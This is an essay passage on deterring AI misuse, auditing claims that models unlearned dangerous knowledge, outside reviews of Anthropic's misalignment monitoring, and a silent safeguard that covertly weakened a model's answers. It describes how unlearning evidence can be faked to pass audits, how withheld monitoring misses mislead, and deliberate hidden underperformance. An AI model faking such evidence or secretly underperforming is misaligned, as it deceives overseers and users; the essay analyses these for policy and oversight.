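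Hattie Jones's earlier analysis of the same data found that the moral appeal reduced intruders' activity while both threats increased it. Results outside computing are also mixed. Howell and colleagues cite studies in which warnings reduced unsafe driving, tax evasion and open drug dealing but had no effect on prostitution. Warnings about pickpockets seemed to make the problem worse, possibly by advertising the crime.

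In the most encouraging trial, Fisher, Maimon and Berenblum tested other messages on 100 honeypots at a Chinese university. *Examining the crime prevention claims of crime prevention through environmental design* (2021) reports 9,061 intrusions from 3,268 internet addresses. Dividing the paper's totals gives the average number of commands per address.

| What the intruder met | Commands per address |
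|---|---|
| No message | 1.67 |
| A notice that the university owned the computer | 1.59 |
| A request to enter the password again | 1.54 |
| A notice that the computer was under surveillance | 1.52 |
| A notice that an administrator looked after the computer | 1.12 |

The notice about an administrator reduced activity by about a third and was the only one that made intruders significantly less likely to return. An administrator may act on what they see, whereas a recording may go unread. If this carries over to AI, "a member of our safety team reviews flagged accounts" would be a better warning than "we log requests."

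The trial by Howell and colleagues is limited evidence that warning banners deter attackers. The share of addresses that came back was about 32% after both the surveillance notice and the administrator notice, but only the reduction after the administrator notice was statistically significant, and only barely. More than nine in ten commands downloaded a file, which suggests that many of the intruders were automated programs. A banner can't deter a program that doesn't read it, so including these programs would make any effect on human intruders look smaller. Some of the human intruders may also not have understood the banners, a possibility Howell and colleagues raise.

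All of these intruders saw the warning only after they had done the hard part, breaking in. A chatbot usually refuses a forbidden request before the user has gained anything, so a warning at that point might work better. But warnings can also teach attackers to be careful. Fisher and colleagues describe an experiment in which intruders were more likely to erase their tracks when a computer had both a surveillance banner and visible monitoring software. Someone misusing an AI who sees a similar notice might spread their next requests over several accounts.

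### The Tularosa study

Warnings might also slow down attackers who carry on. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 123 participants in the Tularosa study, in which professional security testers each spent a day attacking a copy of the same simulated company network. Every copy contained 50 real computers. Some also contained 50 decoys, which looked real in a network scan but which nobody could break into. The researchers told some testers that "there may be deception on the network," whether or not there was any.

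| | Told nothing | Told there might be deception |
|---|---|---|
| **No decoys** | 35 testers | 28 testers |
| **50 decoys** | 30 testers | 30 testers |

In *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022), every tester who faced the decoys set off a decoy's alarm before breaking into a real computer. Successful uses of the testers' favorite attack fell by 65%. Half the machines were decoys, and about 52% of the commands that named a target went to them, which is close to what one would expect if the testers couldn't tell decoys from real computers.

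Testers did worse when they were told about the deception. Among those who faced decoys, the informed testers misidentified 45% more machines than the uninformed ones and targeted twice as many decoys. Many specialists had believed that deception must stay secret to work, and Ferguson-Walter calls the result a radical finding.

In an earlier pilot, the same three testers attacked a network on four occasions about six months apart. On the first, they didn't know about the decoys. They aimed 83% of their attacks at decoys, which made up 19% of the machines, and blamed the failures on their own typing or their tools. On the second, they knew about the decoys, which made them more cautious but didn't help them find any. On the third, the researchers told them there were decoys when there were none. The testers spent much of their time looking for decoys and confidently labeled some real machines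 as fake.

Before the fourth attack, the testers received the decoy system's user guide. They still had trouble identifying the decoys, but they now knew what would set off an alarm and avoided it by using older, slower methods. This supports announcing that a defense exists while keeping its workings private. The defense still slowed the testers when they knew how it worked, though this evidence comes from only three people repeating one exercise.

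These results seem to contradict the earlier argument that a chatbot's decoy answers lose much of their value once attackers know about them. The likely reason is that a chatbot's answers are often easier to check than decoy computers. Attacks on real computers often fail too, so a failed attack doesn't expose a decoy, and a tester who suspects one has more work to do but no better information. Where a chatbot's answers are also hard to check, announcing decoys might slow attackers in the same way.

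The Tularosa testers couldn't be deterred, because they were paid to attack that network. They also had only a day or two, and no defender was pursuing them. The study therefore measures how much a known defense slows attackers who stay, but it doesn't measure how many would leave if they could.

### Hidden trackers and car thieves

Attackers deterred from one target may move to another. Two studies of LoJack, a radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car, show that this depends on whether thieves can tell which cars have it.

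Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied American cities where car owners could install Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply as more owners installed it, while other crimes hardly changed. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had a transmitter, so they had reason to steal fewer cars overall. Owners who bought one received less than a tenth of its total benefit, and most of the rest went to people who hadn't.

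Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied a program in Mexico in which Ford put the device into certain new models in some states but not others, so thieves could know which cars to avoid. The risk of theft for the protected cars fell by 48%, but thefts rose in states without the program, offsetting about 18% of the reduction. The program still prevented far more thefts than it displaced, but the displaced thefts fell on people without the device, whereas the hidden devices in American cities had protected such people too.

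A simple model explains the difference. Suppose a share h of cars has a hidden device, and stealing one of these leads to an arrest with probability r. A successful theft is worth G to the thief, and an arrest costs L. A thief who can't tell the cars apart should give up stealing altogether when

h × r × L > (1 − h × r) × G, or h > G / (r × (G + L))

If a stolen car is worth $1,000, an arrest costs the thief the equivalent of $15,000, and a hidden device leads to arrest 80% of the time, theft stops being profitable once about 8% of cars have the device. A 10% share would therefore protect every owner, while at 5% thieves would carry on as before, though the police would catch more of them. If stickers identify the protected cars, thieves take the others, and owners of unmarked cars get no benefit no matter how many cars have the device.

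The deterrent also depends on publicity, because a thief who has never heard of the device has no reason to fear it. Everyone can know that some cars have it, as long as the owners hide which ones. The equivalent for AI would be for a company to announce that it investigates some suspicious accounts and reports serious cases to the police, without revealing which accounts it is watching.

These two studies can't isolate the effect of visibility. They covered different countries and decades, and in Mexico the protection came with particular car models instead of being chosen by individual owners. The contrast in their results fits the model, but other differences between the places may have contributed to it.

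### Would AI misusers give up or move?

None of these experiments involved people misusing AI. Attempts to misuse a chatbot take little effort, attackers are often anonymous, and other models may be less well guarded, all of which affect how well the results carry over.

The penalty for being caught matters most for hidden protection. In the car example, an arrest cost the thief 15 times what a stolen car was worth. Suppose a harmful answer is worth $1,000 to a misuser, and the only penalty is a banned account that costs $30 to replace. With the same 80% chance of being caught, the formula gives a threshold of 121% of models, so this penalty wouldn't deter the misuser even if every model had the safeguard. Each attempt would have a 20% chance of gaining $1,000 and an 80% chance of losing $30, for an average gain of $176.

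Hidden monitoring could deter serious misusers only if it led to something worse than losing an account, such as a criminal investigation. An investigation requires the company to know who they are. A company that checks its customers' identities can make this threat credible, but the checks burden honest users who value their privacy.

A silent safeguard that only weakens an answer works differently from the hidden tracker, because nobody pursues the attacker. It may limit what attackers gain, but it gives them no reason to avoid other models. Refusals are visible, so a misuser can learn in a few seconds whether a chatbot will refuse, while a car thief may have to risk arrest to learn whether a car has a tracker. Misusers can also look up which companies have a reputation for strong safeguards, much as thieves in Mexico could know which Fords to avoid.

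Displacement is a serious concern for chatbots because an attacker can open a different one in a minute. By contrast, moving to another Mexican state takes a car thief considerable effort, and most of the prevented thefts did not reappear elsewhere.

Suppose 100 people try to get harmful help from a well-guarded model, and 5% succeed. The company then adds a warning that drives away 60 of the 100. Fifteen give up, and 45 move to a weaker-guarded model, where half succeed. The company may conclude that the warning worked, because its own failures fall from five to two, but another 22 or 23 people now get harmful help elsewhere.

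Whether this is worse overall depends on how much the other model can do. If its help is just as dangerous, total harm is nearly five times what it was. If its help is only a tenth as dangerous, total harm falls by about 15%. The warning leaves total harm unchanged when the other model's help is about 13% as dangerous.

The example assumes that people who fail at the guarded model wouldn't switch to another model without the warning. If they would have switched after a few refusals, the warning only saves them time, and the company can't fairly blame the warning for the harm that follows. Any effective safeguard sends some attackers elsewhere, with or without a warning.

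Warnings should therefore do the most good when they protect abilities that no weakly guarded model has, because an attacker who gives up can't get the same help elsewhere. But the moth experiment suggests that these attackers may also be harder to deter. Hungry birds facing a lot of competition were the most willing to try the orange moths, and a misuser who can get help from only one model may be similarly willing to test its warnings.

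An AI company could measure part of this by copying the honeypot trials. It could show a plain refusal to half of the people who make a forbidden request and add a warning for the other half, then count how many in each group try again within a week. If 40% normally try again, about 360 people in each group would give the company a good chance of detecting a fall to 30%. The company would have to link accounts that seem to belong to the same person. Otherwise, it would count someone who opened a new account after the warning as having given up.

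Such a trial would not show who had moved to a competitor. Companies could find out by comparing records of suspicious users, but this raises privacy problems, and rivals may be reluctant to do it. They could instead check whether similar requests rise at other companies after one company introduces a warning, much as Gonzalez-Navarro looked at theft in neighboring states. Neither method would detect people who switched to an open-weight model on their own computers.

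## Can outsiders trust a claim that a model was made safe?

A warning about a model's safeguards deters only people who believe it, and a regulator gains little from a disclosure that it can't check. As explained earlier, a signal is honest only if making a false claim would harm the developer more than it would benefit them. The claim "we removed the dangerous knowledge from this model" fails that condition when nobody can check it, because a developer can write it just as easily when it is false.

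### How to fake forgetting

A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge doesn't prove that a model lacks that knowledge. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 multiple-choice questions on a dangerous subject, each with four possible answers. A model that used to get 70% right now gets 25%, which is what guessing would produce. The developer may have removed the knowledge, or it may have trained the model to answer such questions at random or added a filter that recognizes the subject. In the last two cases, the knowledge would still be available to anyone who got around the training or the filter.

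Outsiders can sometimes detect a clumsy fake. If the developer trained the model to avoid the right answers, the score might fall to 15%. A model without the knowledge would almost never score that low on 1,000 questions, so the result would suggest that the model can still identify the right answers. A careful developer would therefore aim for 25%, the score expected from guessing.

Developers can also make a false claim without lying. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) looks inside models modified to forget certain data and separates the information that was removed from the information that remains. Some models passed tests of their answers but still held information about the data, which the paper calls residual knowledge. Developers relying on those tests could honestly have reported that the data was erased. The paper ranks checks by how much assurance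 they give, with tests of a model's answers lowest.

Dishonest developers have more options. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) assumes a provider that controls the whole training process. Such a provider can change the training data, alter the logs that an auditor reads, or fine-tune the finished model until it passes.

Researchers knew about this problem before most of the current methods existed. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) considered a provider that wants to skip unlearning and pass the check with fine-tuning that takes little compute. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024), sorted the existing checks into two types and built a fake unlearning process that beat each type while keeping the information. This early work mostly concerned people who wanted their own data deleted. Removal of dangerous knowledge is harder to check, since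 nobody can list every fact that should be removed from a model.

The strictest claims are easier to test because they are mathematical. In *certified unlearning*, a developer promises that the unlearned model is statistically hard to tell from one that never had the data. For any possible result S,

P(unlearned model gives S) ≤ e^ε × P(clean model gives S) + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, no result can be more than about 11% likelier under one model than under the other. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes an auditor that looks for evidence against such a promise by working out the smallest ε that the observed behavior allows. For certified methods, this minimum was very small. For uncertified ones it often exceeded 50, and a promise with ε = 50 allows differences of more than 10²¹ times, so it is worth nothing.

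This result has limited use for chatbots, because most certified methods need a training problem with a simple bowl-like shape (*convexity*), which large language models don't have. The audit can also show that a promise is false but can't confirm that it is true, since a method may pass only because the auditor was weak.

Penalties can partly make up for imperfect tests. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models a regulator that chooses how many inspections to run and fines a company it catches faking. More inspections raise the chance of detection, though each one adds less than the last. Suppose faking saves a company $200,000 and the fine is $1 million. Faking then loses money on average once the chance of detection passes 20%. If each inspection catches a fake 10% of the time, two inspections give a 19% chance of detection and three give 27%, so three are enough. This assumes the inspections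 are independent, but a company that has tuned its model to one kind of test will probably pass that test every time.

### What a trace proves

Auditors can use the same traces that let attackers detect unlearning. If a company says it made a model unlearn a subject and an auditor finds no difference between the old and new models, the company probably did nothing. But finding a trace shows only that some training changed how the model handles the subject. A model that merely scrambles its answers also has a strong trace, and brief retraining often brings suppressed knowledge back.

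A better test of removal is to retrain a copy of the model on the subject and compare how quickly it learns with a model that never learned the subject. If the copy needs 100 training steps and the other model needs 10,000 to reach the same level, most of the knowledge was still there. Retraining requires access to the weights, so only the company can permit this test on a hosted model. A failed attempt doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, because another attempt might recover it.

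A developer that hides traces from attackers seems bound to hide them from auditors as well. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that it needn't, because the two have different access. The company holds both the original and the unlearned model, while an attacker can only query the one in service. Their audit measures, for each answer,

G = average over the answer's tokens of [log p_original − log p_unlearned]

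where p is the probability each model gives to a token. G should be large for forgotten material and near zero for everything else. The audit score is the chance that a random forgotten item has a larger G than a random retained one, so 0.5 is worthless and 1 is perfect.

Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods, mainly on questions about invented authors. Eight gave usable audit evidence. Only three of those also fully passed the test for leaks to outsiders, and all three damaged what the model was supposed to keep.

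The remedy has two stages. The first trains the model directly on the audit measure until G is at least 6 for forgotten answers, which makes each token about 400 times less likely on average. In the second stage, the original model drafts every reply, and the system rejects drafts with a large G and tries again. With both stages, the three methods that had failed the audit gained more than 0.30 on its score, and outsiders could no longer easily spot the forgotten material.

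The method is clever engineering but doubtful proof of deletion. Tiwary and colleagues present it as an advantage that a developer can build the audit evidence by design. A developer who wanted to fake unlearning could do the same, since the score measures how unlikely certain answers have become, not whether the knowledge behind them is gone. The company also computes the score itself. The original model still generates the replies and still contains all the "deleted" data, so anyone who stole the company's weights would get that data too.

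### Telling the auditor but not the attacker

A company may have good evidence that a model was made safe but be unable to publish that evidence safely. It then needs to convince one audience without revealing sensitive details to another, and the available methods prove quite different things.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private outside review | That somebody outside the company saw the evidence and reached a judgment | Whether the reviewer is competent, independent and free to speak |
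| Redacted public report | That the company has publicly committed itself to the parts left in | Whether the missing parts point the other way |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the company ran a stated computation correctly | Whether that computation removes the knowledge |
| Hardware attestation | Which software and weights a machine is running | Whether they are safe |

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A company could use one to show that it had run a particular unlearning procedure on its model while keeping the weights and the dangerous documents private. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025), which concerns models that several parties train together, reports that such methods are often practical only for small fragments of a model. It also discusses shared ledgers, such as blockchains,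 that record each step of the unlearning so that nobody can secretly change the record later, though a ledger doesn't ensure that the entries were accurate when they were made.

In *hardware attestation*, a secure chip signs a fingerprint of the program and files it has loaded. Anyone who trusts the chip's maker can compare that fingerprint with a published one. With private review alone, a company could show the reviewer one model and sell another. With attestation, the reviewer could test a model, publish its fingerprint and let customers confirm that the service runs the same weights. An attacker would learn nothing useful about the safeguards from the fingerprint. But companies update their models and classifiers often, and each update would need a new fingerprint and, strictly speaking, a new review.

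*TrustErase* (2026) has an authority do the checking instead. A client asks a provider to make a model forget something, such as one category of image, and the authority compares the model's outputs or internal activity with what the procedure should have produced. If they match closely enough, the authority certifies that the provider did what the client asked. This catches a provider that skipped the work, but a provider can still be certified for using a shallow method.

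All three technical approaches check that a company took a particular safety measure. A person who understands the evidence still has to judge whether that measure was enough, and for now AI companies mostly rely on such people.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks its models pose and keeps fuller versions private. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in eight claims that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning behavior that serves aims their developer didn't intend. One claim is that the company would probably contain harm from several kinds of misalignment, and an appendix describes how it monitors its models' work inside the company. This monitoring covers the models rather than customers, but it raises the same disclosure problem, because a full account of what it misses would help anyone trying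 to evade it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

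A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore have been accurate but quite misleading. The models were probably safe enough, but more because they were weak than because anyone had made them safe, and that reason will stop applying as models improve. In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) likewise accepted Anthropic's conclusion that one of its models was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate and relied partly on evidence that appeared later. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no." Outside reviewers should say separately whether a claim is true and whether the company has shown it.

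Readers have some reason to trust the October review, although Anthropic could veto its publication or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic redacted nothing, and they made only minor changes after its feedback without altering their conclusions. The review is also severe, which is some reassurance, since a reviewer who wanted to please the company would be unlikely to have written it. But Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal report. They could compare Anthropic's private and public accounts, but they did not test the monitoring.

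Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had given the company's general defense of withholding evidence, which was that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Anthropic would therefore give outside evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. This reasonably explains why it withheld the examples, but not why the public version left readers with too favorable a view of the monitoring. A sentence or two could have corrected that view without describing any example.

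In the same announcement, Anthropic gave a METR team access much like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. The company can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Critics doubt that this amounts to oversight. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that Anthropic can withdraw the access whenever it likes, and that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Even so, the October review shows that METR can be blunt with Anthropic. It doesn't show what would happen if METR lost its access for being blunt. METR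 has acknowledged that risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

### Which evidence gets withheld

A company that withholds evidence purely for security can still mislead the public, because failures are the most useful evidence to an attacker. Suppose a monitoring system faced 100 incidents, caught 80 and missed 20. To avoid showing attackers how to get through, the company withholds 15 of the misses and five of the catches. The public sees accurate reports of 75 catches and five misses, and concludes that the system catches 94% of incidents, when the true rate is 80%.

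The company could avoid this by publishing the totals for all 100 incidents and letting a reviewer with access confirm them. If even the totals are too sensitive to publish, the reviewer can say whether the hidden evidence supports or weakens the company's claim, as Jurkovic and colleagues did.

In one case, Anthropic's public and private reports differed in wording. In its public August report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it omitted Anthropic's uncertainty about whether the speedup had already exceeded two.

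Readers also need to know how much a conclusion rests on evidence they can't see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, says at the start that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least judge how much they are taking on trust.

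Anthropic's stated reason there was to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That may justify hiding training methods, but it is a poor reason to hide safeguards, which a company should usually want its rivals to copy. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly through publications, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Published evidence also lets outside scientists form their own views and judge whether the evaluators are competent. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, but wants outsiders to have to trust only the evaluators' honesty, not every judgment they make.

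Attackers who learn from a review that a company's monitoring is weaker than it looks may think an attack is more worth trying, but the review withholds examples, so they still have to find the gaps themselves. The company can reduce that risk by fixing the worst gaps before the review comes out, as in coordinated disclosure.

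## What silent safeguards cost honest users and overseers

An outside reviewer can ask a company for the evidence behind a safety claim, but a chatbot user usually has only the answer. A silent safeguard can make that answer worse without giving the user any reason to doubt it. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, whose silent safeguard lasted less than two days.

### The paragraph on page 13

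Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In the launch post, Anthropic said classifiers would pass requests in three areas (cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and promised to tell users whenever this happened. Anthropic disclosed a fourth area only on page 13 of the 319-page system card. It said it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train a model, and that users would not see this.

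Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. Anthropic gave three examples of how it might weaken an answer.

*Prompt modification* changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees. A *steering vector* leaves the text alone and changes the model's internal activity while it writes. If h is the activity at some layer of the network, the system replaces it with

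h + α · v

where v is a direction associated with some trait, such as less expert answers, and α sets the strength. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains only an adapter, a small set of added weights. In a common version, a layer's table of weights W becomes

W + B · A

where A and B are much narrower tables. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W holds about 16.8 million numbers. If A and B are each eight numbers wide, they hold about 65,500 between them, or 0.4% as many, so a company can cheaply add them for one request and leave them out of the next.

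With any of these methods, the user still sees a fluent answer under the name Fable 5. Anthropic estimated the affected traffic at only 0.03% and expected the safeguard to have little effect on anything except frontier model development.

Weakening one ability without disturbing others seems to have been difficult. In the card's section on model welfare, Anthropic reported that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase those signs. That is some evidence that the company had fixed the worst problems, but it doesn't show how often the safeguard spoiled an honest user's work.

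### How outsiders found out

Outsiders learned of the safeguard because Anthropic had described it in the card. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reports instead that researchers had noticed something odd while using the model. The other accounts trace the discovery to the card, and none describes a test that detected the safeguard. There was little time for such a test, since the backlash began within hours of the release.

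An experience reported after the reversal suggests that users would have struggled to notice silent safeguards. A commenter under *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* had asked Fable 5 to check some doubtful mathematics in a machine learning paper, and got a notice that Opus 4.8 had taken over. The commenter thought the work was good and wrote that they would not have known about the switch without the notice. A deliberately weakened answer might be easier to spot than one from Opus 4.8.

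If Anthropic had left that paragraph out of the card, the safeguard might well have lasted for months. Anthropic suffered for a disclosure that a less candid company would not have made, and other companies could learn from this not to disclose. Disclosure rules therefore matter more here than they would if users could find such safeguards themselves.

### Criticism and reversal

*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* separates two complaints that people often treated as one: that Anthropic was withholding its best model from AI researchers, and that it was doing so secretly.

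Much of the criticism concerned power. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, according to Goldman. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led an Anthropic project to build an AI scientist, worried about the effect on research that uses AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. These objections would apply to a visible restriction too.

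The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert objected to the secrecy, writing in Interconnects that a model that gets less intelligent "without notifying me is categorically misaligned AI." He meant that a model should not appear to help a user while working against them, even if its developer made that choice.

Understanding AI reports that Anthropic gave in late on Wednesday evening. The company called invisibility the wrong tradeoff and switched to the visible fallback it used for the other subjects, but kept the restriction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic added a national security argument that foreign adversaries should not be able to use Claude to optimize their own chips.

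The reversal therefore addressed only the complaint about secrecy. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but wrote that this did not fully repair the broken trust.

Anthropic also revised the system card on June 11, recording the change in a changelog and keeping a short account of the first version in the welfare section. That is better than silently replacing the text, but the card no longer includes the original paragraph. The changelog is a poor substitute for the original wording, because overseers and anyone else checking what the company told the public have to rely on copies that critics made at the time.

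### Mistakes that nobody can report

Safety classifiers make many mistakes, and companies learn about them partly from annoyed users. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it told users how to report requests they thought had been wrongly flagged, through a feedback command in its coding tool, a thumbs-down button in its apps, and an appeal form for programmers. All three depend on the user knowing that a classifier acted.

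People can find a visible mistake quickly. By the time Understanding AI reported that "What is protein?" had triggered a downgrade, the same question got a normal response. A company might have found that error by itself, but it is easier to find when users post screenshots of it. If Fable 5 had given a slightly worse explanation of protein, the reporter would probably have blamed the model.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that silence also weakens the company's incentive to improve the safeguard, because nobody complains about a false positive they can't see. The safeguard could also grow broader over time. Users might notice that the model had become worse at some task, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was a broader safeguard or an ordinary decline in quality.

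Anthropic could have measured its own errors by having staff review a sample of flagged requests, and it promised to keep improving its detection. But outsiders couldn't have done such a review and would have had to trust the 0.03% figure. According to thezvi, many people on social media didn't trust it and confidently claimed that the true rate was much higher.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

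A silent safeguard can also distort research on the model. Suppose a model without any safeguard would solve 60% of an independent tester's AI development tasks. A silent safeguard acts on half the tasks and cuts the success rate on those to 30%. The tester measures 45% and publishes that as the model's ability. Someone who relies on that figure to judge how much AI could speed up its own development will underestimate the danger.

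Anthropic's staff could avoid this problem by testing Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model without the safeguards. Most academics had only Fable 5, so the error would mainly have affected independent researchers, who are supposed to check the company's figures.

Visible fallback distorts a test much less than silent weakening does, because the tester can count the fallbacks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic reported average scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8, and said that Fable 5 had fallen back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its attempts. Readers can see that Fable 5 lost most of its advantage over the older model, probably because of the fallbacks. With silent weakening, outsiders would have seen the lower score without the explanation.

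Safety researchers had a further reason to worry, because much of their work, such as studying a model's internals or changing how it is trained, is close to frontier model development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that its author spoke to many friends in the field in the first day. Almost none of them could tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard, and they became very hesitant to use Fable 5.

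Some of these researchers study whether a model might secretly underperform or sabotage its user's work. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 also considers the risk that a misaligned model could undermine research at other AI developers, and thezvi notes the tension between this concern and the new restrictions. If a developer sometimes weakens answers on purpose, a researcher who finds suspiciously poor work on an AI project can't tell whether the cause is an ordinary mistake, a misaligned model or a safeguard working as intended. An investigator could ask the company, but the company would need to have recorded every intervention and be willing to share the record.

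### Suspicion spreads further than the safeguard

The 0.03% figure covers requests that the safeguard would have changed, but leaves out people who got the model's best answer and had reason to doubt it. thezvi argues that this second group matters more. thezvi also argues that if people worried about 3% of their requests, a silent downgrade on 0.03% would be more disruptive than a visible one on 0.3%.

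A rough calculation shows what this argument depends on. Let a visible downgrade cost the user 1 unit, a silently weakened answer cost s units, and a needless worry cost w units. Per 100 requests, silence is worse when

0.03s + 3w > 0.3

If a weakened answer does as much damage as a visible downgrade (s = 1), silence is worse when each worry does more than 0.09 units of harm. For someone who would spend ten minutes dealing with a downgrade, that is about a minute spent wondering whether an answer was genuine. If weakened answers do five times the damage, because people build on them without knowing, the threshold falls to 0.05. But if only 0.3% of requests cause any worry, the threshold in the first case rises to 0.9, and silence probably does less harm.

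thezvi's 3% is a guess for the sake of argument, and nobody seems to have measured how many people were worried or for how long. The figure would presumably fall as the news faded. It could also jump whenever someone posted a strange answer about machine learning, since neither the user nor anyone reading the post could rule out the safeguard.

Worried users also change how they work. thezvi quotes researchers who described removing certain words from their projects to avoid triggering the classifiers. They were probably mostly joking, but a team that did this would make its own notes harder to read because of a safeguard that might never have affected it.

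A serious objection to all this, which thezvi also raises, is that every AI company inhibits some of its models' outputs in ways users can't see, if only through training. Users get no notice when data filtering has left a model without a fact. On this view, Anthropic did openly and narrowly what the whole industry does all the time.

The comparison is partly fair. A filtered model has the same gaps in knowledge for every user, so a test of its virology knowledge gives a result that applies to all of them. A safeguard that acts only on some requests makes the same model better for one person than another, so one person's test is a poor guide to what another will get. Users also know that a model may lack knowledge, but they generally assume that it isn't deliberately performing below its ability.

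### Did visibility bring more false positives?

Anthropic had warned that visible safeguards would wrongly downgrade some honest users, at least while the company improved its classifiers. Critics who demanded visibility were asking other people to accept some of this harm, including many who had never heard of the dispute.

The prediction was hard to check because the visible safeguard on AI development had hardly any time to produce useful data before other things changed. On June 12, a day after the revised card appeared, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone. The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, it also had a new cybersecurity classifier.

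| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Anthropic revises the card to describe a visible safeguard on AI development | Anthropic warns of more false positives |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier | More flags during routine coding and debugging |
| August 7 | Anthropic narrows the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests |
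| September 1 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 | Roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users |

The September figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), which also gives an 85% reduction for biology. That probably repeats the August improvement, because Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1 had the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic reported fewer cybersecurity false positives than at Fable 5's launch, though the classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, another of its models. Fable 5.2, released on November 9, also has strong safeguards in both areas.

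The cybersecurity safeguards, like the biology ones, therefore became more precise while remaining visible. But none of these figures covers the classifier for AI development, the only one that went from silent to visible, so Anthropic may have been right that it became less precise. The July increase doesn't settle this either, because it came from an attempt to block a particular attack.

The remaining false positives still cause problems. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a later Terminal-Bench comparison because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

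Notices did not end suspicion either. According to paddo, many users insisted after the July return that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking group showed in a day that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already announced that its new classifier would flag more harmless coding requests, but evidently many people had missed this or didn't connect it with what they saw. This was still better than June, because outsiders could investigate the rumor and quickly get an answer.

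### What content moderation suggests

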